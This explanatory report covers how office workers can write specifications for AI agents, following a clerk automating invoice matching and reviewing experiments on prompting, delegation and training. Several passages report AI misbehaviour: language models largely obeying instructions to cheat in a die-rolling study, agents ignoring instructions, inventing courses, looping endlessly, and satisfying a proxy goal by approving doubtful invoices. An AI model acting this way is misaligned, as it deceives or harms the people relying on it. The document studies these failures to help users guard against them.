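Models have changed a great deal since 2023. Nielsen cites GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks that usually take an expert a few hours. In December 2025, independent experts preferred the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to that of a human professional on 60% of the tasks and rated another 14% as ties. Models have improved further since then. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do now, and an employee who learned a list of "things AI is bad at" that year would avoid giving an agent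 work it could do well.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues add that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out, and they acknowledge that they tested only one task outside it. Whatever the model, the clerk can't tell whether the agent is good at a task from her own sense of its difficulty or from the polish of the output. She could instead run the agent on fifty of last year's invoices, including the awkward ones, and compare its results with what the firm did. She should repeat the trial when the supplier changes the model.

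A trial on old invoices would show her the agent's specific mistakes in work she understands, whereas the training in the BCG experiment gave general advice about a tool. The trial is a reasonable response to the finding, although neither experiment tested it.

### Who should build the agent

The clerk may also have to choose between building her own agent and using one that head office provides. She knows which suppliers send two invoices for one delivery and which ones always get the order number wrong. A central team probably doesn't, but it has more experience building software and can maintain the agent.

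AI Founders reports failures with both centrally built and employee-built tools from Anthropic's interviews. At one law firm, hardly anyone used the central team's automations, which became known as "zombie" apps. Elsewhere, employees built their own tools and saved on subscriptions, including one that had cost $10,000 a year, but somebody then had to review and maintain those tools. These are anecdotes, so they don't show which approach works better on average.

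A Harvard Business School trial could provide a better comparison. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026) is a registered experiment at a large company, designed to compare agents that draw on local knowledge, an agent developed centrally, and Microsoft's standard Copilot assistant. The company expected about 2,000 volunteers from about 7,000 employees and planned to assign them randomly to four groups of roughly equal size. The public registration does not explain how the fourth group differs.

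The experiment was due to run from 17 to 27 February 2026. Its main outcome is the quality of the work, and the researchers also planned to examine how long people took, how they delegated and how good they thought the AI's output was. In April 2026 the registry entry still listed no results.

Even good results would leave some of the clerk's questions unanswered. Participants complete set tasks over a short period, so the trial can't show whether an agent still works after the person who built it changes jobs. Participants also all receive the same training in generative AI and agents before they start. The trial can therefore compare ways of building an agent, but it can't show whether the training helped anyone choose the right work for one.

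## Mistakes beginners make when instructing an agent

Once the clerk has decided which steps to hand over, she has to write the specification. She knows the suppliers and the paperwork better than any programmer would, but she will probably brief the agent as she would a new colleague. She may also be slow to notice her mistakes, because most invoices are routine and the agent will process them correctly with almost any wording of the instructions.

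### How much depends on the writer

Does the wording of an instruction still matter much now that models are so capable? In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the economists Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that haggled over a used car.

Each participant wrote a "strategic playbook" for an agent that would buy a 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent that would sell one. The agents then negotiated with other participants' agents. If they failed to agree, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Each pair therefore had $4,000 to divide, and neither side gained anything without a deal. Participants earned a bonus proportional to what their agents gained, so they all had the same goal. They saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting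 their own.

The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated for themselves. Some of the variation was chance, because a language model can respond differently to the same instruction each time. But the results also depended on who wrote the instructions. The writers' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. A numerical representation of the instructions explained 63%.

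Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues your aims "machine fluency". They also describe a "specification hazard", which arises because an instruction, like a contract, can't cover every situation. An employer can partly make up for gaps in a contract by giving the employee a reason to care about the result, such as a bonus. A bonus does nothing for an agent, which fills gaps according to tendencies the user can't inspect. The result depends on how well those tendencies happen to match what the user wanted.

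The experiment shows that writers differ, but not that a course would reduce the differences. Trainers can't tell from the 63% figure which features of the wording helped. Haggling also involves an opponent, unlike matching invoices.

A better model may make up for some of this. Imas and colleagues saw little difference between models, but Anthropic found one in *Project Deal*, a marketplace where agents traded its employees' belongings. According to Practical Ecommerce, agents running on the stronger model, Opus, earned $2.68 more per sale and paid $2.45 less per purchase than those on the smaller Haiku. In *Project Deal*, though, Claude interviewed the employees and their answers shaped the agents' instructions, so the employees had help that the clerk may not get.

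### What researchers have seen beginners do

Researchers studied people's trouble with chatbots before they studied agents. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2023) observed people without AI expertise as they designed instructions for a chatbot that took no actions. The participants tried wordings haphazardly, drew broad conclusions from single results, and expected the chatbot to take instructions as a person would.

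Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who had never used an agent. Each person thought aloud while attempting two tasks, with 20 minutes for each. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a talk, or budget $2,000 for personal or professional development. Participants used Manus or OpenAI's Operator, two agents that could control a web browser.

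Most participants did reasonably well, partly because the researchers had chosen tasks they knew to be doable. Still, 14 of the 31 met at least one operational error. Shome and colleagues mostly blame the products. They identify five barriers:

- agents can do different things from what users expect;
- they presume trust before they have earned it;
- they don't adapt to different ways of working;
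- they demand and produce too much communication;
- they fail to recognise their own limits.

Some apparent beginner's mistakes are also design faults, and a course can address only the user's part in them.

The participants were not typical office staff either. Twenty used generative AI daily or almost daily, and 25 had at least a bachelor's degree. They worked on one-off personal tasks and could see the result within minutes, whereas the clerk is writing a standing instruction for hundreds of invoices. The table shows how direct the research evidence is for each mistake.

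| Mistake | Observed in beginners using agents? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out what the writer takes for granted | Yes | A case from a business course |
| Giving no exceptions or stopping rule | Only the effects, such as agents going round in circles | Simulations; systems built by developers |
| Setting a measurable stand-in for the real goal | No | Company software; an experiment on deliberate cheating |
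| Dictating steps where a goal was needed, or the reverse | Yes for steps; the reverse among finance students | Experienced users' opinions |
| Assuming a colleague's common sense | Yes, in a few cases | The chatbot study; experienced users' opinions |
| Judging from one or two trials | Only related behaviour | The chatbot study; probability |

### Leaving out what the writer takes for granted

Underspecification means leaving out a requirement the writer has in mind, so the agent must guess it. People do this because knowledge they use every day no longer feels like information they need to state. One of Shome's participants said of the agent, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

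Another participant, planning a holiday, noticed that the agent never asked whether he wanted one bed or two, or a view of the pool. A third asked for slides about bats and got photographs with hardly any text. The agent had apparently assumed he was an expert who could talk over pictures, but he knew too little about bats to do that.

Some requirements are hard to write down even when people remember them. Many participants wanted to choose their own flights because their preferences depended on one another, which made a good flight easier to recognise than to describe in a rule. Someone might accept a stop if it earned frequent-flyer miles, for example, but not if it meant landing at midnight.

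A short instruction isn't always a mistake. One participant thought he had to supply source material for his slides and was pleased to find that the agent did the research itself. If the agent guesses wrong about a slide, the user can ask for another, so the user has little reason to spend an hour on the specification. Leaving out details matters when a wrong guess would cause serious problems or when nobody will see it.

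A business school case comes closer to regular use at work. *Johns Hopkins Business School professors on the MBA* (Triantis, Agarwal and Gao, 2026) describes a nonprofit executive who built an agent to send him daily briefings on funding opportunities. At first it sent long, general lists. The briefings improved after he told it what his organisation needed and what fundraising the organisation had done before. This is one success story from professors who teach the course, but it shows why the employee has to write this part of the instructions, which relied on information only the executive had.

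The clerk's equivalent might be a supplier that sends a pro forma, a preliminary bill, a week before each real invoice. Everyone in her office knows not to pay it. But the pro forma has the right order number and price, so an agent that matches invoices to orders would prepare payments for both it and the real invoice. A stronger model might detect the words "pro forma" at the top of the page, but it could not infer that the chair supplier had agreed a new price with her by telephone.

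### No exceptions and no stopping rule

Beginners tend to describe how a task normally goes. For example, an invoice arrives, matches its order and is sent for payment. They leave out the cases that don't fit and when the agent should give up. An agent that gets stuck may just try again, whereas a person gets bored or embarrassed and asks for help.

In a study by Shome and colleagues, some slide-making websites blocked Operator when it tried to make slides, but it kept trying or froze without an error message. One participant said it "just was kind of circling". Others wanted a pause or stop button. The researchers did not test whether a stopping rule in the instruction would have helped, so the study does not show that leaving one out caused the problem.

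Agents behave similarly in simulations where no beginners are involved. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), researchers had buyer and seller agents bargain over consumer products. Some pairs got stuck in long negotiations and never reached an agreement. Some buyers offered more than the retail price, and some sellers accepted less than the goods had cost them. A limit on the number of rounds would end the long negotiations, and a firm maximum price for buyers and minimum price for sellers would address the bad offers and sales.

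Instructions should also cover what the agent does when it has nothing to report. The fundraising agent had no opportunities to report on some weekends and holidays, and its users concluded that a brief, honest blank report is better than a long one full of irrelevant material. Triantis explains this through opportunity cost, since the executive could have spent his reading time on something else. In the clerk's case, if the agent pads its daily summary with trivial remarks, she will also learn to skim it and may miss the line about changed bank details.

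Suppose a clerk writes, "If the purchase order is missing, ask the supplier for it." The supplier's contact has left the company and nobody reads the mailbox. The agent emails every morning for three weeks, and the invoice passes its due date. Or the supplier replies that the order was verbal, and the agent asks again for a document that doesn't exist. The clerk would have telephoned on the third day, but her instruction didn't include that.

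### A measurable stand-in for the real goal

A clerk who uses an agent to process invoices wants the firm to pay the right supplier the right amount, once. That is hard to measure each day, so she might tell the agent to empty the queue by five o'clock. This usually serves her goal, because correct invoices leave the queue quickly. But when invoices are doubtful, the agent can empty the queue by treating them as correct.

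No study in this section documents a beginner making this mistake with an agent. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) gives examples from commercial software instead. A ride-sharing algorithm set to maximise profit urged drivers to move to create artificial surge prices. A rent-setting program marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" took part in unlawful price fixing. Companies had set the goal in both cases, so the examples show how a profit target can go wrong but not how often employees would choose a bad one.

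Köbis and colleagues then tested whether people cheat more when they delegate through a broad goal. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported their own rolls. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing a set of examples for the machine to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

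| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | About 15% |

These figures come from an experiment with 597 people. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues explain that a dial lets people profit without spelling out the lie, as they must when they write a rule such as "if I roll a 2, report a 6". The researchers had not expected explicit rules to lower honesty too, but the rules did.

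The evidence does not show that vague written instructions make people cheat. When 390 participants instructed agents in ordinary language, about a quarter said they had asked for some dishonesty, close to the rate with explicit rules. Independent raters put the share at 40%, still far below the roughly 85% who did not choose full accuracy on the dial. The dial result therefore applies directly to software that offers a slider between speed and caution, and only by analogy to a written specification.

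The clerk is not trying to cheat anyone either. Like the people at the dial, she can ask for a result without spelling out how the agent will get it. If she had to write "when a price looks wrong and it is nearly five o'clock, pay it", she would notice the problem at once.

An agent can also treat a limit as a target. In the bargaining simulation, buyer agents with a large budget settled sooner than those with a small one, although their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. If the clerk lets the agent accept price differences of up to £200, she may mean £200 as the most she would tolerate, but the agent may stop looking for explanations for smaller differences.

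### Steps where a goal was needed, or the reverse

Some of Shome's participants thought they had to give the agent a task one step at a time. They put only the first step in their opening prompt, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Others wrote a long, detailed first prompt because they feared the agent would go astray. Many came to feel that everything depended on getting the first message right.

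Experienced users also favour detail. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals who had adopted AI early to specify the same long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. For the colleague, the participants wrote a "compass", which explained the purpose of the work and left plenty of freedom in how to do it. For the AI, they wrote "railway tracks", with detailed steps, background documents, success criteria and compulsory check-ins.

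One participant's project was to explore a new product opportunity. The instructions for the AI contained everything in the human version, plus a request for a daily report on what the AI had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next. The participant also told the AI never to make assumptions and to get in touch whenever it was uncertain. A human colleague would have found this overbearing. Participants did not expect an AI to mind, and they saw no harm in giving it far more to read than a person could manage.

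The participants never ran these specifications, so the study shows what experienced users believe an AI needs, but not whether detailed specifications work better. Those beliefs come from models the participants had used before, and some of the detail may become unnecessary as models get better at inferring what people want. Detail can also do harm. If the clerk writes, "Copy the order number from the top right corner of the invoice", the instruction fails for every supplier that prints it somewhere else, whereas an agent told to find the matching order would probably manage.

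The opposite mistake is to give only a goal when the method matters. In a finance course at Johns Hopkins, students built trading bots around a model that predicted stock returns. According to Triantis, the bots treated events as independent, ignored the order in which they happened, and traded no better than a coin flip. The students then turned the timeline into explicit rules, and the bots returned 17.2%, compared with a 4% loss.

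This is also a case of omission, because the students knew that past events affect later ones but had not thought to say so. The size of the improvement is uncertain because it comes from a classroom simulation, and a single pair of returns isn't enough to tell how much was due to luck in the market. Students who build prediction models are also more technical than the clerk.

The order in which invoices arrive matters. Suppose a supplier bills for 120 chairs, notices a mistake, and two days later sends a corrected invoice that replaces the first. If the agent treats the two invoices as separate, it will match both to the purchase order and prepare two payments. The order of steps can be just as important. The agent can read the date or the total first, but somebody must confirm new bank details by telephone before the agent uses them, and a general goal such as "keep supplier records up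 to date" doesn't include that requirement.

### Assuming a colleague's common sense

No specification can be complete, so people rely on the reader to notice when something is odd. A clerk handing invoices to a colleague would never think to write a rule about an invoice for 12,000 chairs, and she wouldn't need one, because the colleague would see that it was odd and show it to someone.

The 16 professionals in the study by Petridis and colleagues expected an AI to follow the letter of an instruction but miss its spirit, and to "steamroll" ahead when it should stop. They left things out of their instructions for a human colleague because they trusted the colleague to ask. They had worked with AI a lot, so their caution probably reflects experience that beginners lack.

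Some beginners quickly discover how agents differ from colleagues. One of Shome's participants expected the agent to ask for more information about her slides, but it never did. Another found that Manus had invented courses, and would have preferred it to say that it didn't know, as a colleague usually would have.

Köbis and colleagues found a starker difference between people and language models given the same written instructions. About half of the human agents refused to cheat as much as possible when instructed to, although obeying would have earned them more. GPT-4, the first model tested, overwhelmingly complied, as did GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old now, and newer ones may refuse more often. Prohibitions worked best when the researchers named the exact task and added them to the user's instruction, but even these usually did not stop the cheating completely.

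That result concerns dishonest instructions, and the clerk's are honest, but it still suggests that she shouldn't count on an agent to object as a colleague might. Suppose her manager tells her to delay all payments until the last possible day, and she passes this on to the agent. An experienced bookkeeper might point out that one small supplier will be unable to pay its staff, but the agent may delay the payment without raising the problem.

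It is possible to overcorrect. The same professionals wanted a future AI to examine their goals, point out ambiguities and push back on unclear requests. If agents learn to do this reliably, a beginner who briefs one as they would a colleague will do less damage. Until then, it is safer to assume that the agent will make a plausible guess and carry on.

### Judging from one or two trials

The clerk writes her specification and tries it on two invoices. Both results are correct, and she might understandably feel ready to switch the agent on. This is very little evidence that the agent is reliable, because a failure that happens once in twenty invoices will probably not show up in a test of two.

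If the agent mishandles 5% of invoices at random, it will make about 20 mistakes a month on 400 invoices. Two trials would still both succeed about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), ten would all succeed about 60% of the time, and fifty about 8% of the time. Even fifty trials without an error can't rule out an error rate of almost 6% by the usual statistical standard.

The kinds of invoice in a test matter as well as the number. Fifty randomly chosen invoices may include no part deliveries or duplicates, so a clean result wouldn't show how the agent handles them. Wharton Generative AI Labs ran roughly 26,000 tests on shopping agents for its report "Agentic Shopping is Complicated and Contingent". The agents recommended products consistently when they saw only the product page but, as the title suggests, the results were more complicated once the researchers added other influences to the shopping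 process. Good results on two tidy PDFs likewise show little about how an agent will handle a mailbox full of forwarded messages, reminders and excuses.

Comparing two versions of an instruction takes even more trials, because the same text can produce different results each time, and a better result from the second version may be luck. Researchers account for this by running many trials. MIT Sloan describes a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then negotiated with one another over 180,000 times. The clerk can't run that many trials, but she can run the same ten invoices through both versions several times.

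The direct evidence that beginners judge too quickly comes from the 2023 chatbot study. Shome and colleagues observed a related problem with agents, where people drew the wrong lesson from a failure. When Operator froze, many participants kept rewording their prompts, although the wording hadn't caused the problem. Some blamed their own computers. Similarly, the clerk could spend an afternoon improving her instruction when the actual problem is that the agent's access to the mailbox has expired.

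Participants' satisfaction was also a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. On a standard usability questionnaire, they rated the agents "Good" to "Excellent" on average, and they were generally impressed even when they could not finish a task. Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty explains part of this. If a trainer asks new users after one session whether their agent works, most will probably say yes.

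### A figure that does not measure employees' mistakes

Writers on AI agents often use one statistic to argue that people give bad instructions. *The Agent Specification Gap*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, presents it as a finding that "specification-related issues" account for 41.77% of all failures. A trainer could easily conclude that a good writing course would prevent two in five failures.

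The percentage comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which used benchmark tasks to examine how seven developer-built systems of cooperating agents failed. It did not study employees. The percentage is a share of the failures found in those runs, so it doesn't show how often an agent fails or how often anyone writes a poor instruction.

The category's name caused much of the confusion. Cemri and colleagues called it "specification issues" in an early version of their paper. In the October 2025 version, which covers 1,642 recorded runs, they call it "system design issues" and put it at 44.2%.

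*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same classification, lists some of these failures. The agent ignored an explicit instruction in 11.8% of failures, did not recognise that the task was complete in 12.4%, and acted outside its assigned role in 1.5%. Better-written instructions might prevent some of the failures to recognise completion, but they would do little where the agent disregarded a clear instruction. In 6.8% of failures, the agent met an ambiguity and proceeded without asking. This sounds most like the result of a beginner's omission, but it belongs to a different category.

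The blog post also attributes 79% of "production breakdowns" to how people specified tasks. The study examined benchmark runs, not production use, so it can't support that claim either. I found no comparable figure for non-technical employees in this research. To get one, somebody would have to collect failures from real deployments and work out which ones a better specification would have prevented.

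### A flawed invoice instruction

The clerk's first draft might look like the invented example below. A human assistant who had worked in the office for a year could follow every line. The right-hand column shows what an agent could do with the draft.

| Line | Instruction | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process the invoices that arrive in the accounts mailbox. | The mailbox also receives pro formas, credit notes, reminders and monthly statements. The clerk can tell them apart and takes for granted that the agent will too. |
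| 2 | Copy the order number from the top right corner. | This dictates a step. Some suppliers print a delivery number there, and the agent may search for an order that doesn't exist. |
| 3 | Find the order and check that the price is right. | She means the price per item, the quantity delivered and the total. An agent that checks only the price per item will accept a bill for 120 chairs when 100 arrived. |
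| 4 | Ignore small differences. | She is thinking of pennies lost in rounding. The agent must guess what "small" means, and whether it applies to one chair or the whole bill. |
| 5 | If the price is wrong, sort it out with the supplier. | She wants a draft email that she can send. "Sort it out" could also mean sending the email and agreeing a new price. |
| 6 | Keep chasing until they reply. | There is no stopping rule. If nobody reads the supplier's mailbox, the agent may send reminders for weeks while the invoice becomes overdue. |
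| 7 | Always use the supplier's latest bank details. | The latest details may be in an email from a fraudster. She assumes that anyone would find a sudden change suspicious. |
| 8 | When everything matches, prepare the payment. | A duplicate matches the order as well as the original did. The line also ignores the order of events, such as a corrected invoice that replaces an earlier one. |
| 9 | Make sure the queue is empty by 5 pm. | The empty queue stands in for correct payments. The agent can reach it by accepting doubtful invoices. |
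| 10 | Use your common sense and ask me about anything important. | The agent has to decide what the clerk considers important. It may ask about a blurred logo and not about new bank details. |

The lines also affect one another. When the invoice for 120 chairs arrives at £95 each, line 4 allows the agent to treat the overcharge of £10 a chair as small, and line 9 makes that more likely late in the afternoon. If the agent does query the price, line 5 lets it accept a compromise of £90, and the firm overpays by £600. The clerk would not discover these problems if she tested the draft on two invoices from her tidiest supplier, which prints the order number in the top right corner and always charges the agreed price.

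## Teaching people to write complete instructions

Most of the faults in the clerk's draft came from things she knew but did not write down. A course might train her to spot such gaps. One randomised experiment has tested this kind of course, but its participants wrote instructions for chatbots and small games, not for AI agents.

### The ROPE experiment

In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) call their method requirement-oriented prompt engineering, or ROPE. A requirement is a condition the result must meet, such as opening every reply with a one-line summary. They argue that software can increasingly take over the phrasing of a prompt, but users must still supply their own requirements.

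The study randomly assigned novices to two groups, which had 15 people each after two who disengaged were dropped. The participants came from fields such as literature, psychology, graphic design and mechanical engineering, and 18 of the 30 were not native speakers of English.

Everyone took a 20-minute test, trained for 40 minutes and took a second 20-minute test. In each test, participants saw a working chat assistant and a working game, and wrote prompts to get a language model to reproduce them. The assistants gave travel advice or helped with outlines. The games were Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4, with unusual features such as crossing out the winning cells.

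The ROPE group trained by describing what a Tetris game and an email proofreader had to do, without writing full prompts. A tutor chatbot responded to the most serious gap or mistake. If someone forgot the title, the chatbot might ask what was at the top of the board. Once a participant had a requirement right, the software showed an expert's wording of it. The software could also build a faulty game from a vague requirement. For example, someone who wrote only that keys should move the pieces might get a Tetris game in which pieces could move upwards.

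The control group watched a 20-minute YouTube tutorial with the usual advice, such as giving clear instructions and assigning the model a persona. They then practised on the same two tasks with ChatGPT.

Each score was the average of two percentages: the share of an expert's requirements that the prompt stated correctly, and the share of the intended features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt. The ROPE group's average rose from 21.9% to 40.9%. The control group started at 24.8% and gained 0.7 points.

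Most of the improvement came from omitting fewer requirements. ROPE participants left out 3.2 on average in the second test, down from 5.6, but the number they stated wrongly or ambiguously rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. When participants could run and revise one of their prompts, eight of the 15 in the ROPE group made real changes to the requirements. Five of the eight succeeded fully, two succeeded in part and one added a wrong requirement. Only two in the control group changed any requirements, and the others altered the wording or left the prompt alone.

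Ma and colleagues also ran the prompts through a popular tool that rewrites them automatically. This raised the control group's gain to 7.3 points, well below the ROPE group's 19. The tool sometimes added what any game needs, such as a message for a tie. It never added the instruction to cross out the winning cells, because there was no hint of it in the user's prompt.

### How far the result carries

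Thirty people is a small sample, and they took the second test straight after the training, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. Even the best of them scored only 63%.

It is also unclear which part of the training worked. The ROPE group received tailored feedback and saw model answers, while the control group had neither. Ma and colleagues suspect the feedback mattered most, since control participants found ChatGPT's responses too erratic to learn from. ROPE participants also spent longer on the second test (19 minutes versus 14), so some of the gain may reflect extra effort.

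A bigger problem for the clerk is that ROPE trained people to notice requirements in working examples they had in front of them. She instead has to remember that one supplier sends a pro forma a week before each bill, and the training may not help much with knowledge that has become habit. The experiment also measured skill in a test rather than behaviour at work, since nobody deployed anything.

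No exact replication seems to have appeared, but two later studies come close. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) gave some first-year engineering students a 45-minute lesson on describing a small program so that a model could write it. Other students had an equally long lesson on reading code. Among the 55 students analysed, scores rose by 10.8 points after the prompting lesson and 1.1 after the code-reading lesson. The difference was less than one problem on an eight-problem test, and a gap that size would appear about one time in 18 if the lesson had no effect. The students who took the prompting lesson had also practised in the format of the test.

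Their confidence rose by 35 points, far more than their scores. This is worrying because the BCG consultants did worst after a short training in prompting.

Researchers at Accenture tested their own tutoring software on 15 professional developers, who averaged almost ten years' experience. *Prompt Coach* (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an hour of coaching through questions raised the average quality of the developers' prompts from 63 to 72 out of 100. An AI model gave the scores, and there was no control group, so practice alone could explain the rise. Even these experienced developers began with prompts that were clear but left out the awkward cases. Clarity did not change with coaching, and the largest gains were in stating constraints and saying what should happen when something fails.

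### A procedure for writing the specification

The method translates into six steps that a non-technical employee can follow:

1. State the goal in a sentence or two, including which kind of failure would be worse.
2. List the requirements, meaning what must be true of every result.
3. List the prohibitions and exceptions, and say when the agent must stop or ask.
4. Write test cases, each with the result you expect.
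5. Run them where the agent cannot send or pay anything.
6. Revise the line that caused a failure, then run all the tests again.

An experiment with software suggests that the third step matters, though beginners will be tempted to skip it. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 people who had taken coursework on requirements write Python programs with ChatGPT. One third worked without a template, one third filled in a light template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and assumptions, and one third used a longer template that also asked for forbidden behaviour, unusual cases, conditions that must always hold, and which results to prioritise when several would be valid.

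The programs failed an average of 21.5 of the 33 hidden tests without a template, 19.7 with the light template and 11.4 with the long one. A simple comparison of the groups suggests the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but an analysis that corrected for the number of comparisons was inconclusive. The long template also made people more sceptical. Those without a template overestimated their program's success by about 23 percentage points, while those with the long one underestimated it by about 22. Underestimating is safer than overestimating when someone is about to switch on an agent that prepares payments.

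Test cases help with writing the instructions as well as with checking. Many of Ma's participants forgot to ask for a message when a game ended in a tie, because they had never tried playing one to a tie. Similarly, the clerk may not think of a rule for duplicates until she has to decide what the agent should do with one.

### The corrected invoice instruction

Here is the clerk's instruction after she followed the procedure. As before, the agent drafts and prepares while people send and release.

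| Part | Corrected instruction |
|---|---|
| Goal | Prepare payments so that each supplier receives the right amount, once, for goods we ordered and received. A late payment is better than a wrong one. |
| Documents | Process only invoices from suppliers on the established list. Leave everything else for me, including pro formas, credit notes, reminders and statements. |
| Matching | Find the order number wherever it appears. Check the price per item against the order, the quantity against the order and the delivery note, and the total. |
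| Differences | Accept up to £1 on the whole invoice, for rounding. Hold the invoice if the difference is larger. |
| Queries | Draft an email to the address in our supplier record and leave it for me to send. Do not agree a new price. If nobody has replied three working days after I send it, tell me and I will telephone. |
| Duplicates | Look for another invoice, paid or unpaid, from the same supplier with the same invoice number, or with the same order number and amount. If you find one, or if an invoice replaces an earlier one, prepare no payment and show me both. |
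| Bank details | Use only the details in our supplier record and never change them. If a message gives different ones, hold all payments to that supplier, do not reply, and tell me at once. |
| Payment | If every check passes, prepare the payment for the manager to release. |
| Anything else | If a document does not fit these rules, or two rules conflict, leave it and tell me why. You do not have to empty the queue. |
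| Daily report | At 4 pm, list what you held and the reason. If you held nothing, write only that. |

She then writes five test cases, starting with an ordinary invoice. Without that one, an agent that held everything would pass.

| Test invoice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 120 chairs ordered, delivered and billed at £85 each | The agent prepares a payment of £10,200 for the manager. |
| The same order billed at £95 a chair | No payment. The agent drafts an email querying the £1,200 difference and does not send it. |
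| A duplicate of an invoice the firm paid last week, with "-A" added to the invoice number | No payment. The agent shows the clerk both invoices. |
| A correct invoice with a new bank account and a covering letter that gives a telephone number | No payment, no reply and no change to the supplier record. The agent alerts the clerk, who calls the number already on file. |
| 120 chairs billed when the delivery note shows 100 | No payment. The agent holds the invoice and drafts a query about the missing 20. |

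Suppose her first rule on duplicates mentioned only the invoice number. The agent would treat the third invoice as new because of the "-A" in its number, and prepare a second payment. She would then extend the rule to cover invoices with the same order number and amount. The wider rule also catches some legitimate invoices, such as equal monthly instalments on one order, so she has to decide whether preventing duplicate payments is worth those interruptions.

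After that change, she should run all five cases again, several times each. When Onagh and Nayebi gave participants a new requirement partway through, eight of the 72 revised programs failed a test they had passed before. She can use five cases to check whether the rules work, but five are far too few to estimate how often the agent will make mistakes.

### Letting the AI ask

The clerk could instead have an AI model interview her and write the specification from her answers, which may help if she cannot think what she has left out. In *LLMREI* (2025), an AI interviewer asked people about software they wanted. The better of its two versions fully drew out 61% of the requirements in the researchers' scenarios and another 13% in part. An interview like this would give the clerk a good start on a specification, but it could easily miss the rule about bank details.

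The result also depends on the person answering. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) tested models on clarifying software requirements and found that the models did much better when users gave explicit, detailed answers than when the answers were vague or the requirements changed.

Current models also do not reliably ask the right questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine recent models on 74 web tasks, worded either as in the original or as simulated users of different ages and backgrounds would phrase them. Average completion fell from 69% with the original wording to 44% with the users' wording. Only 24% of the agents' questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not restore its completion rate on the users' requests. An AI model played all the users, so real employees might answer differently.

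Being asked questions by an assistant can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or booking a dinner. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Some of its recommendations broke a requirement that participants could see on the screen.

People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They were especially likely to accept a fault in the part of the decision that a question had covered, perhaps because they felt the assistant had understood them on that point. The assistant only gave advice, but a clerk who has just spent half an hour answering sensible questions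 about invoices may well skim the resulting specification.

It may be better for the software to show its assumptions. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that people using a spreadsheet agent struggled to state their requirements and noticed the agent's decisions only after it had carried them out. The paper's tool lists these decisions before the agent acts on them, such as how to treat missing values, so that the user can change them. The clerk can get something similar from an ordinary chatbot by pasting in her draft instructions and asking which decisions they leave open.

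AI can also improve a person's draft. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (Mircea et al., 2026) reports that AI revisions made stakeholders' requirements clearer and closer to what the stakeholders wanted.

### Inferring the rules from past decisions

A person could also show the AI what they have done before instead of describing what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches using choices between lotteries, such as a certain small prize or a chance of a larger one. The 267 participants made 13 choices, wrote instructions telling an agent how to choose for them, and then made 13 new choices. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict the new choices from the old ones, and another tried to do so from the written instructions. Participants could earn a bonus from the agents' choices, so they had a reason to write well.

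| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

As few as two earlier choices worked as well as the written instructions, provided they came from the less obvious questions. Showing choices worked better overall than stating instructions, but by less than half a decision in 13, and 28% of participants did better with their own instructions.

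The last row suggests that words can convey these preferences about as well as choices can, but that people have trouble describing them. The AI's instructions were more than six times as long as the participants' and referred more often to expected value, the average payout over many tries. The gap between the two agents tended to be smaller when a participant's instructions were closer in meaning to the AI's, but this similarity explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap. The AI's advantage also depended on the model. When GPT-5.4 both wrote the instructions and made the predictions, it got 71% right, no better than with the participants' instructions.

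An accounts office has years of past decisions, so the clerk could ask a model to draft rules from last year's invoices. Without being told, it might find the supplier that sends pro formas. But her records leave out some of the facts behind her decisions, whereas a lottery choice puts all the relevant facts on the screen. If she accepted a higher price because of a telephone call, the records show only that she paid £95 against an order for £85, and the model may infer that the firm tolerates overcharging. Past mistakes would also look like policy. And if no fraudster has ever written to the firm, the records contain no decision about a false bank account.

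### What better models change

Better models make some writing skills less valuable. Models can already phrase a prompt, tidy a draft and suggest common exceptions, so a course that spends its time on personas and special phrases is teaching people to do what software can do for them.

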